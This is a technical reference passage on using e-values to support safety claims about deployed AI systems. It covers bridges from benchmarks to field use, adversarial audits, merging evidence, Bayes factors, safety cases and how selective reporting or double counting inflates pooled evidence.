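An e-value against hypothesis A counts against hypothesis B only if B implies A. In that case A is true whenever B is, so the e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whenever B is true. For example, a failure rate of at least 1 in 100 implies a rate of at least 1 in 1,000, so an e-value against a rate of at least 1 in 1,000 counts in full against a rate of at least 1 in 100. But an e-value against a rate of at least 1 in 100 can't be used against a rate of at least 1 in 1,000. With the bet q = 0, 299 trials without a failure give an e-value of 20 against the higher rate but only 1.35 against the lower one.

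*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) discusses a related requirement called coherence, under which the evidence against a broad hypothesis should never exceed the evidence against a narrower one that it contains. P-values, Bayes factors and some e-values can violate this requirement when an analyst calculates a separate number for each hypothesis. A tester can avoid the problem by using the e-value for the broad hypothesis as the e-value for the narrower one too.

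A benchmark measures failures only on its own cases, so its null hypothesis is that the system fails on at least a share s of those cases. To use the result as evidence about the field, a tester needs a bridge assumption of the form "if the field failure rate is at least t, the benchmark failure rate is at least s".

### When a benchmark supports a field claim

Suppose a company's assistant answers billing questions, and testers sort users' requests into kinds. They build a benchmark by drawing real requests at random within each kind, and every kind appears at least half as often as it does in the field. Each kind then adds at least half as much to the benchmark failure rate as to the field rate, so if the field rate is at least 1 in 1,000, the benchmark rate is at least 1 in 2,000. With q = 0, 5,990 benchmark trials without a failure give an e-value of 20 against the field null.

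That is twice as many trials as the field would require, but the company can run them before release. The number of trials needed depends on the kind of request that the benchmark under-represents most. If one kind appears only a tenth as often in the benchmark as in the field, s falls to 1 in 10,000 and the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. The assistant also has to run with the same instructions and tools as in the field, and graders have to apply the same definition of failure.

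Suppose the company uses three independent benchmarks of short questions and sees no failures in 3,000 trials on each. The product of their e-values is about 8,140. In the field, 5% of uses are long sessions in which the assistant operates other software. The assistant fails in 1 in 20 of those sessions and never fails otherwise, so its field failure rate is 2.5 in 1,000. The benchmarks contain no long sessions, so the field null can be true while every benchmark failure rate is zero. This product is therefore not evidence for the field claim, although it is strong evidence about short questions.

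Adding a small field record can hide this gap. The same system has a 78% chance of completing 100 field trials without a failure. If it does, the product rises to about 9,000, but the field trials contribute a factor of only 1.1.

### What passing an adversarial test shows

Adversarial testers look for failures, so their failure rate says little about typical use. They often choose each case in light of earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* addresses this by testing two opposed null hypotheses:

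- The model's null is that the system reaches a target accuracy in every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use, such as 5%. Rejecting it shows that the system has a weak group.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will settle on weak groups within a budget of m cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's null, the auditor repeatedly picks a group, draws a case from it and bets that the system will do worse than the target. Suppose the target accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets on 60%. A wrong answer then multiplies the e-value by 2.67 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.71. If accuracy in the chosen group really is 60%, the e-value reaches 20 after about 16 cases. The test needs so few cases because 60% is far below 85%. It would need many more to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of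 1 in 10,000.

The test of the auditor's null bets in the opposite direction and starts only at case m. The paper proves that no anytime-valid test can do better than chance before then, because the auditor could still find a weak group later in the budget. A pass shows only that at least one group picked from case m onwards meets the target. To conclude that no weak group exists, the tester also has to assume that the auditor would have found one if there were one.

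The paper calls an auditor "asymptotically consistent" if, whenever a weak group exists, the auditor eventually settles on groups below the target. With such an auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows. A method that keeps exploring while it learns where the system fails can meet this condition. Meeting it does not guarantee that an auditor with 40 or 70 cases has searched well enough, because the condition concerns only the long run.

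In experiments with 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated systems that were worse at chemistry, weaker auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty systems. Their verdicts were correct about those audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness. Adaptive auditors detected the fault more often, and one given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no weak group, the better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept finding its hardest questions.

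A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The target was 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the content of the queries to concentrate on those with low agreement.

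Even a perfect audit of this kind would not establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of request that makes up 0.7% of use, and never fails otherwise. In any group that makes up at least 5% of use, its failure rate is at most 14%, so it meets an 85% success target in every such group. But its overall failure rate is 7 in 1,000.

Auditors who write or generate their own test cases also need to connect their results to field use. The results apply to the cases their method tends to produce, so a group of cases where the model performs poorly may be rarer in the field than in the tests. Finding such a group still gives the developer a fault to fix. A pass is more likely to mislead, because the method may never produce the inputs that cause failures.

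### Claims that need several sources at once

Sometimes each source can test only one part of a field claim. Suppose every use is either ordinary or an attack. Then

field failure rate ≤ failure rate in ordinary use + (share of uses that are attacks × success rate of attacks).

If the field rate is at least 1 in 1,000, at least one of the following must be true:

- The system fails in at least 1 in 2,000 ordinary uses.
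- At least 1 in 100 uses is an attack.
- At least 1 in 20 attacks succeeds.

If all three possibilities were false, the right-hand side would be below 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05, which is 1 in 1,000. The tester can use a benchmark for the first, field records for the second and adversarial tests for the third. The smallest of the three e-values is valid evidence for the field claim, by the same proof as for the claim that every site is safe.

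With q = 0, the three parts need 5,990 clean benchmark trials, 299 logged uses without an attack and 59 failed attacks. If the e-values are 40 for the benchmark, 25 for the field records and 6 for the adversarial tests, the field claim has an e-value of 6, the smallest of the three. The product of the three e-values is 6,000, but even if the sources are independent, that supports only the claim that at least one of the three possibilities is false.

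Two of the parts each need a bridging assumption. The benchmark has to cover ordinary use, and the testers' attacks have to succeed at least as often as real attacks. The second assumption becomes less plausible as attackers study the released system and share methods. The operator also has to recognise attacks in the log, because an unnoticed attack counts as ordinary use but may look nothing like the benchmark's test cases.

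The minimum can also help to support a bridge. Suppose the company in the billing example is unsure whether its benchmark covers every kind of request. It can check that fewer than 1 in 2,000 field requests fall outside the covered kinds. This takes 5,990 field requests, all of covered kinds, and nobody has to judge whether the assistant answered them correctly. Failures on covered requests then have to stay below the other 1 in 2,000, so the benchmark failure rate has to be below 1 in 4,000, which takes 11,982 clean trials to show.

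### Weights for sources about the same claim

If a field failure rate of at least t would make every source's null true, each e-value measures evidence that the rate is below t. The tester can multiply the e-values if the sources are independent, or take a weighted average whether or not they are. Suppose that before seeing any results, the tester gives field records a weight of 0.6 and the benchmark and adversarial tests 0.2 each. If the e-values are 30 for the field records, 60 for the benchmark and 4 for the adversarial tests, the weighted average is 18 + 12 + 0.8 = 30.8.

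The tester can set the weights by how informative they expect each source to be, but a small weight does not correct for a false bridge. If the short-question benchmarks in the earlier example had a weight of only 0.1, their product of 8,140 would still add 814 to the average. A tester who doubts a bridge can limit the damage by capping that source's e-value. A cap keeps a valid e-value valid because it can only lower the value. With a cap of 20 and a weight of 0.1, a source with a false bridge can raise the expected value of the average to at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. The chance of wrongly reaching 20 is then at most 14.5%. This is well above 5%, but without a cap the expected value would have no such limit.

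### Field data and updates in a safety case

A safety case makes these bridges explicit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a case into claims, evidence and arguments, and describes an argument as the bridge between evidence and a claim. An e-value belongs with the evidence, while the assumption that a benchmark covers field use belongs in the argument, where a reviewer can challenge it.

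In the paper, the role of field data is to confirm that safeguards still work in real use. Logs should be recent and authentic, and an operator should be able to trace each entry to a version of the system. The paper's template for updates starts with the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. Three arguments support this claim: the developer followed a controlled process for the change, the new version is no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and field indicators stay within limits set in advance. Field data is therefore collected after release and can reopen the safety case.

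The template requires the comparison between versions to show "no statistically significant degradation". As with the earlier checks on new releases, an e-value against the hypothesis that the new version is worse by more than a stated margin would be stronger evidence. Another template, for cases with several safety thresholds, requires developers to declare in advance how they will combine the measurements and to analyse correlations between them. A merging rule with fixed weights or clusters meets that requirement.

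Such links to the field are rare. In the paper's review of 112 studies, at most 10% connected safety claims to operational monitoring. The paper's case study is a government system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and a human reviewer gave inconsistent decisions 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The acceptable limit was 5%. If each tender counted as one trial, six inconsistencies in 200 would give an e-value of only 2.4 against the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more, with the bet placed on a rate of 2.5%. Applying the result to real tenders would still need a bridge from the synthetic ones.

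### Converting p-values and pass marks

Many benchmark reports give a p-value. If the report also includes the number of trials and failures, the tester should calculate an e-value directly from those, using a bet chosen without looking at them. Otherwise, a calibrator can convert the p-value. Vovk and Wang prove that a decreasing, non-negative function f is a calibrator exactly when its integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One family is

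f(p) = c × p^(c−1), for any c between 0 and 1.

With c = 1/2, this is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The table compares several choices.

| Function | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1/2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 50 |
| c = 1/10 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 50 | 398 |
| Average over all c | 1.8 | 4.5 | 20.8 | 118 |
| 1/√p − 1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 30.6 | 99 |
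| Best c for each p (not valid) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 53 | 399 |
| 1/p (not valid) | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The loss is large. With c = 1/2, the e-value reaches 20 only when the p-value is 1 in 1,600, which takes 7,375 clean trials instead of 2,995. The tester must also choose c before seeing the p-value. Some software reports the result for whichever c makes it largest, known as the Vovk–Sellke bound. Its expected value under the null can be infinite, so it is not an e-value and the tester should not combine it with e-values.

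If a report gives only a pass or failure on a test with a 5% error limit, the tester can assign an e-value of 20 to a pass and 0 to a failure. The expected value under the null is then at most 0.05 × 20 = 1. Because a single 0 would reduce any product of e-values to 0, the tester can instead average each value with 1, which gives 10.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure. The tester has to choose the conversion before learning the result, and the original test must have had a valid stopping rule.

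A p-value P and an independent e-value E for the same null also combine without a calibrator, because P/E is itself a p-value. For a fixed E, P/E is at most 0.05 when P is at most 0.05 × E, which has a probability of at most 0.05 × E under the null. E averages at most 1 under the null, so the overall probability is at most 0.05.

For example, dividing a benchmark p-value of 0.08 by an independent field e-value of 4 gives a p-value of 0.02, provided that the benchmark p-value is valid under the field null hypothesis. Converting the benchmark p-value to an e-value with c = 1/2 and multiplying would give an e-value of 7.1, whose reciprocal is 0.14. Division is much more powerful here, but it produces a p-value, so the tester can no longer add evidence by multiplication.

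### When is a Bayes factor an e-value?

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the system is safe divided by their probability if it is unsafe. When a hypothesis allows many failure rates, the analyst averages the probability over them, weighted by a prior distribution. Chugg and colleagues explain that a Bayes factor is always an e-value if the null contains a single distribution, but often is not if the null contains several and the analyst averages over them.

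The null that the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000 shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose an analyst spreads the prior evenly over all failure rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1, and compares this with a system that never fails. After n clean trials, the Bayes factor is

(n + 1)/(1 − t)^n.

The Bayes factor reaches 20 after 19 clean trials because most of the prior is on systems that fail often, and a few clean trials are enough to rule those out. But a system that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 uses passes this test 98% of the time. After 1,000 trials, the expected value of the Bayes factor for that system is 1,001 instead of at most 1.

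The remedy is to put the whole prior for the null on t, the unsafe rate that is hardest to rule out. The Bayes factor is then the e-value used throughout this reference. It remains an e-value with a prior over *safe* rates, which only splits the starting money among several bets. Some standard Bayes factors are also e-values despite having a prior over the null, such as the t-test Bayes factor, which compares an average score with zero when the scores' variability is unknown.

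*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) states more broadly that a Bayes factor is an e-value under the null. Its proof draws the failure rate from the prior over the null, then draws the data. This limits errors on average over that prior, whereas the definition used here requires a limit at every unsafe rate. In the example, the Bayes factor's expected value averages 1 over the prior, but it is 1,001 at the threshold rate and near zero at high failure rates.

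### The dispute over e-values as evidence

Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria from different schools of statistics, and argue that e-values deserve serious consideration as a measure of evidence. Among measures that can handle hypotheses with many possible distributions, e-values meet the most criteria. E-values limit error rates, do not require a specific alternative, and can be averaged when the dependence between sources is unknown, which is not generally true of Bayes factors.

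A p-value can become invalid even without repeated checks. Suppose a trial of 50 patients has a p-value of 0.1, and a manager who has heard only that the result is promising asks for 30 more patients, then cancels the extension on learning the exact figure. The trial ended at 50 patients, as planned, but its p-value is no longer valid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial. Operators of deployed systems seldom know what they would have done if the log had looked different.

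Chugg and colleagues also acknowledge that two analysts with the same data can place different bets and report different e-values, and that there is no full agreement on which bet is best. They add that a large e-value doesn't necessarily support any particular alternative. For example, a tester can bet that a file-compression program will shorten a supposedly random string. If it does, that is evidence against randomness, but it doesn't show that the program describes how the string arose.

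Polson and colleagues object that a valid threshold is not necessarily a good one for decisions. A Bayesian decision depends on how plausible safety was beforehand and how costly each mistake would be. Their rule is to release the system if the Bayes factor is at least

(prior probability that it is unsafe × cost of releasing an unsafe system) ÷ (prior probability that it is safe × cost of holding back a safe system).

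If the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the cutoff is 100. With q = 0, reaching that cutoff takes 4,603 clean trials. If nine in ten comparable systems are unsafe and the ratio is still 100, the cutoff is 900, which takes 6,799 clean trials. If four in five are safe and the ratio is 40, the cutoff is 10.

This objection is correct about decisions, but the e-value is still useful. The formula needs a prior over unsafe rates as well as the odds and costs, and the 19-trial example shows how much a careless prior can exaggerate the evidence. When the observed failure rate is no higher than t, an e-value that spreads its bets according to the prior over safe rates is never larger than the Bayes factor, whatever the prior over unsafe rates. In that case, a decision-maker can use the e-value as a cautious substitute for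 the Bayes factor.

Chugg and colleagues add that e-values retain a guarantee on expected risk even if an analyst chooses the significance level after seeing the data. A p-value loses its guarantee if an analyst plans to use 5% and switches to 1% after a striking result. The e-value guarantee helps when the stakes become clear only late in testing, but it does not provide the prior odds.

### Hierarchical Bayesian pooling

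A hierarchical Bayesian model is the main alternative to merging e-values. It assumes that each source or site has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the data. Each estimate then moves towards the overall average, and estimates based on little data move the most.

Suppose such a model estimates from many earlier sites that failure rates average 1 in 5,000, and gives this estimate the weight of about 5,000 trials at a new site. The new site's failure rate then has a Beta(1, 4999) prior. After 100 clean trials there, the model gives a 99.4% probability that the site's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a uniform prior, the same trials would give only 9.6%. The e-value from those trials is 1.11.

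Almost all of the confidence comes from the bridge assumption that the new site resembles the others. If the new site differs enough that the system fails in 1 in 100 uses there, there is still a 37% chance that 100 trials show no failures, and the model would then give the same 99.4%. With data from many sites, the model can estimate how much they differ. A benchmark, an adversarial test and a field log provide only three sources for that estimate, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior.

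In return, the hierarchical model provides an estimate for each site and a probability that the site is safe, which e-values cannot provide. It can also treat sources as partly similar, whereas a bridge for an e-value either holds or fails. A tester can combine the two methods by using the hierarchical model to set the bet. In the example, the model's estimate suggests q = t/5 for the new site. The e-value must then count only new trials, as with bets based on earlier releases.

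## How do selective reporting and double counting inflate pooled evidence?

A pooled e-value can overstate the evidence even if every e-value in it is correct. An e-value averages at most 1 under the null only when its low results count along with its high ones. The pooled e-value's average can exceed 1 if someone uses the results to decide which e-values to include, how often to count them or how to merge them.

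### Reporting the best site

Suppose 20 independent sites are all unsafe, and each site's e-value is 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. As in the earlier example of naming safe sites, there is a 64% chance that at least one e-value reaches 20. If the operator publishes only the largest, its expected value is 12.8.

Dividing the largest of the 20 sites' e-values by 20 makes it valid again, whether or not the sites are independent. The largest e-value can't exceed the sum of all 20, and that sum has an expected value of at most 20 under the null. The result is also valid evidence about the site with the largest e-value, because closed testing gives that site an adjusted e-value at least as large.

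If all the e-values are available, averaging them is better than dividing the largest by the number of sites. Vovk and Wang show that a tester could also take twice the second-largest e-value, or three times the third-largest, and so on, and divide by the number of sites. The tester can pick the largest of these results and it is still valid under any dependence, but the average is always at least as large. If the top three of 20 sites have e-values of 60, 50 and 45 and the rest have 1, the first three calculations give 3, 5 and 6.75, while the average is 8.6.

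The divisor has to be the number of sites the operator could have chosen to publish. If a reader knows of only five of the 20 sites and divides by five, the expected value is still about 2.6. No correction is needed if the operator picks one site at random before seeing any results and publishes its e-value regardless of the result.

### Missing and withdrawn sites

Sites with bad results may simply not report. Suppose five independent sites each have an e-value of 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Those at 0 send nothing, and the analyst enters 1 for them, as for a site with no data. Each entry now has an expected value of

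¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75,

and the product of all five has an expected value of 1.75⁵, or about 16.4. It reaches 20 whenever three or more sites report, which happens 10.4% of the time under the null. With every site included, the product would reach 20 only 0.1% of the time.

Averaging does not solve this. If the analyst assigns an e-value of 1 to each site that does not report, the average also has an expected value of 1.75. If the analyst averages only the sites that report, the expected value rises to about 3.05.

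The effect can be much larger with realistic logs. Suppose 12 clinics run 500 trials each with the bet q = t/10, the system fails in 1 in 1,000 uses, and any clinic that sees a failure withdraws. The product for the remaining clinics reaches 20 if at least seven remain, which happens 68% of the time. The product for all 12 clinics would reach 20 only 1.7% of the time.

Omitting an e-value is harmless if the decision to omit it comes before the outcome and depends only on earlier results. Ramdas and Wang note that entering 1 for an e-value is the same as placing no bet, and a bettor can always decline a bet before seeing its outcome. The right entry for missing data therefore depends on why they are missing.

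| What happened | What to enter |
|---|---|
| The site never opened | 1 |
| An accident unrelated to the results destroyed the whole log | 1 |
| The site stopped early | Its e-value when it stopped, including the last outcome |
| The site withdrew after a failure | Its e-value including that failure |
| The site is silent and nobody knows why | 0, or the lowest value consistent with what is known |

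Zero is always a safe value to enter for an unreported e-value because no e-value can be lower, but a single zero makes the whole product zero. A tester who expects some sites not to report can choose in advance a rule that tolerates zeros. If three of five sites report 4 and the other two report nothing, entering 1 for the missing values gives a product of 64, which is invalid. Counting them as 0 and staking half of the money on each site, which averages each e-value with 1 before multiplying, gives 2.5³ × 0.5², or 3.9. The plain average of the five values, with the same two zeros, is 2.4.

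The file-drawer problem is that disappointing studies stay unpublished. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) attributes part of this problem to significance levels fixed in advance. A result that misses the level cannot count as a discovery, so researchers have little reason to publish it. E-values reduce this problem for modest results, because an e-value of 4 still quadruples the product when results are combined. Researchers may still be tempted to withhold a bad result, because an e-value of 0.16 makes the product smaller.

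Selection can also happen within a log, if staff exclude cases as invalid after learning that the system failed on them. With q = t/10, each failure they exclude multiplies the e-value by about ten. Staff can avoid this by deciding which cases to exclude before they see the verdicts.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an e-value is 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise. An analyst receives it once from the site and again in the vendor's summary, and multiplies the two copies. The product is 400 or 0, with an expected value of 20.

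In this example the chance of reaching 20 is still 5%, because the product is large only when the original e-value is. Double counting raises the error rate when it lifts an e-value from below 20 to above it. With q = 0, a site with 1,498 clean trials has an e-value of 4.48, and counting it twice gives just over 20. A system that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 uses has a 22% chance of completing 1,498 trials without a failure.

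Averaging an e-value with a copy of itself leaves it unchanged, but selection can still inflate an average because good results often circulate more widely than bad ones. If each 4 in the five-site example arrives twice and each 0 arrives once, the average of everything received has an expected value of 1.45.

#### Partial overlap

Two reports can share some of their trials, and multiplying their e-values then counts those trials twice. Suppose each report covers 1,500 trials without a failure, and 900 of these appear in both. With q = 0, the product of the two e-values is 20.1, but the 2,100 distinct trials give an e-value of only 8.2. An unsafe system at the threshold rate completes that many trials without a failure 12% of the time. If the records have case numbers, the analyst can count each trial once. Otherwise, the analyst can use the average of the two e-values, 4.49, which is valid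 however much the reports overlap.

Shared prompts are harder to spot because their outputs may differ. Suppose a tester runs 300 randomly chosen prompts ten times each and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. If the system always fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and never on the others, the sample has a 74% chance of including none of the failing prompts. The tester should average the factors from the ten runs of each prompt and then multiply these averages across prompts. With q = 0, this gives an e-value of 1.35, the same as for 300 single trials.

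Incidents also tend to be recorded more than once, for example in a user's complaint, the site's log and the vendor's database. In an alarm test with the bet at ten times t, three records of one failure multiply the e-value by 1,000 instead of 10. If every failure appears three times, the expected factor from a single trial is 1.99 instead of 1, so false alarms become common. In a safety test with q = t/10, the extra records divide the e-value by another 100, so the test is still valid but takes longer.

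Removing duplicates only among the failures is therefore a mistake, but an easy one to make because staff investigate failures most closely. Suppose a logging fault records every trial twice, and staff remove the duplicate failures but leave the duplicate clean trials. If the system fails at the threshold rate and the bet is q = t/10, the e-value has an expected value of about 15 after 3,000 real trials. Staff should apply the same rule for duplicates to failures and clean trials.

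### Choices made after seeing the data

Most pooled analyses involve several reasonable choices, and each combination gives a different number. If an analyst can choose among m valid e-values, the expected value of the largest under the null is at most m, but it may be far above 1. Choosing the weights after seeing the results can be as bad as reporting only the best site, because the analyst can put all the weight on that site.

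Choosing the merging rule after seeing the e-values also inflates the evidence, though less obviously. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, two independent sites each have an e-value of 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The average and the product are both valid e-values, but the larger of the two has an expected value of 1.75, which is above the limit of 1.

The grouping of sites also matters. Suppose four independent sites have e-values of 8, 8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the analyst averages the e-values within each pair of sites and multiplies the two averages. Pairing the two high values gives 8 × 0.5 = 4, while pairing each high value with a low one gives 4.25 × 4.25, or about 18. If each of the four e-values is instead 4 or 0, with the same probabilities as before, the largest product from the three possible pairings has an expected value of 1.28.

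The analyst can avoid these problems by fixing the choices in advance, or by listing the candidates in advance and averaging their results. With ten candidates, the average is at least a tenth of the best result. At q = 0, making up for a factor of ten takes 2,302 clean trials. Averaging does not help if the analyst has already discarded candidates that gave low values.

#### Changing the threshold rate

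Choosing the threshold rate afterwards is less harmful if the claim changes with it. Suppose a site has 1,500 clean trials and q = 0. Its e-value is 4.49 against a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, and 20.1 against a rate of at least 2 in 1,000. The operator can claim that the rate is below 2 in 1,000, even after picking that threshold because it gave a value above 20. If the claim is false, the true rate is at least as high as the chosen threshold, so the e-value against the true rate is also at least 20, which happens with probability at most 5%.

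The chosen threshold acts as the upper end of a confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. The error rate is valid, but the operator's claim is weaker, and readers who still assume the threshold is 1 in 1,000 will misunderstand it.

Pooling e-values can mislead when each site picks its own threshold, because every site can choose the one that brings its e-value to 20. Suppose one site has 3,000 clean trials and picks a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and another has 1,000 clean trials and picks 3 in 1,000. Multiplying their e-values gives about 406, which is valid only for the looser threshold of 3 in 1,000. If both sites use 1 in 1,000, the product is 55.

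### Choices that can safely wait

Looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data invalidates a p-value but not an e-process. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to doing this. They also discuss a well-known study of "power posing", whose lead author recalled testing about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way. Continuing is safe with an e-process because the new results are combined with the old ones. Reporting only the best site is not safe, because it leaves out the sites where the bets lost.

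#### Choosing the significance level afterwards

The guarantee that e-values keep when an analyst chooses the significance level afterwards, mentioned in the previous section, is weaker than it may sound. Koning considers an analyst who claims significance at 1% if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and otherwise tests at 5%. Under the null, the analyst picks the 1% level only when the test is certain to reject, so the error rate given that choice is 100%, or 100 times the claimed level. When the analyst uses the 5% level, the error rate is about 4%, or 0.81 times the claimed level. The expected ratio is

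0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81 = 1.8,

whereas a test at a fixed level would keep it at or below 1. Adding a third level of 0.1%, as in tables that mark results with one, two or three asterisks, raises the expected ratio to 2.7.

With e-values, the expected ratio stays at or below 1 however the analyst picks the level. The ratio is 1 divided by the claimed level for a false rejection and 0 otherwise. The analyst can reject at level a only if the e-value is at least 1/a, so the ratio never exceeds the e-value, which averages at most 1 under the null. Ramdas and Wang conclude that an e-value of 25 supports rejection at 5% or even 4% without any advance commitment to a level. A p-value of 0.04, or even 0.0001, does not support rejection without that commitment.

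The guarantee is an average over all possible results, so it does not limit the error rate among claims made at a particular level. For example, suppose the null is true and an e-value is 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. Every claim at the 1% level is then false, though such claims are rare.

Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, proves that this is the only definition with three properties: validity depends only on how often the analyst reaches each decision, it agrees with the usual definition when the level is fixed, and choosing a level independently of the data cannot make valid tests invalid or invalid tests valid. Some researchers require only that the probability of a false rejection be no higher than the average level. Under that definition, an analyst could reject a true null at the 1% level half of the time and not reject at the 99% level the other half, which would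 make the expected ratio 50.

According to *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026), confidence intervals built from e-values also remain valid if the analyst chooses the error level after seeing the data.

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) extends the guarantee to decision problems that the analyst defines after seeing the data. Ramdas and Wang's simple rule is to take an action only if the loss from taking it wrongly is at most the risk budget times the e-value. Suppose wrongly releasing a system to a few sites causes a loss of 1 unit, wrongly releasing it everywhere causes a loss of 10, and the budget is 0.05. The operator can then make the small release once the e-value reaches 20 and the large one once it reaches 200. If the system is unsafe, the expected loss is at most 0.05. The matching rule for p-values, with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.005, can have an expected loss of 0.095.

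This freedom requires using one e-value for all levels and actions. Suppose an analyst has two e-values based on the same p-value. One is 20 when the p-value is 0.05 or less, the other is 100 when it is 0.01 or less, and each is 0 otherwise. Each is valid, but the larger of the two has an expected value of 1.8, the same excess as in Koning's example.

### What a report has to disclose

A record alone does not determine its e-value. For 6,000 trials with one failure, the e-value is 22 with the bet q = t/10, 10 with q = t/2 and 0 with q = 0. A reader who wants to recompute a pooled value and check that nobody chose it for its size needs the following:

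- **The claim.** This includes the threshold rate, the definition of a failure, and whether the claim concerns one site, every site or an average.
- **All the sites.** The list should cover every site that the operator planned or opened, with the date and reason for each one that closed, withdrew or did not report.
- **The outcomes.** With a fixed bet, the numbers of clean trials and failures at each site are enough. If the tester revised the bet along the way, the reader also needs the order of the outcomes, and if the tester averaged within periods, the counts for each period.
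- **Exclusions and pending verdicts.** The report should say how many cases staff removed, under what rule, and whether they knew the outcomes.
- **The bets and the merging rule.** The reader needs the weights, groups and stakes, with evidence of when the tester fixed them, such as a dated plan held by an outside auditor.
- **Overlap.** Case and prompt identifiers allow a reader to find duplicates. Sites with private data can share coded identifiers instead.
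- **Other analyses.** The report should list the alternatives that the analyst tried, and say who could see which results when deciding to stop.

The list of sites can change the conclusion. Suppose a report gives a pooled e-value of 23, the product from seven clinics that each had 500 clean trials and used the bet q = t/10. The multiplication is correct, but the list shows that 12 clinics took part and five sent nothing. A reader who enters 0 for those five and averages all 12 e-values gets 0.92, which is no evidence of safety. If those five clinics later turn out to have had one failure each in 500 trials, the product for all 12 is about 0.002.
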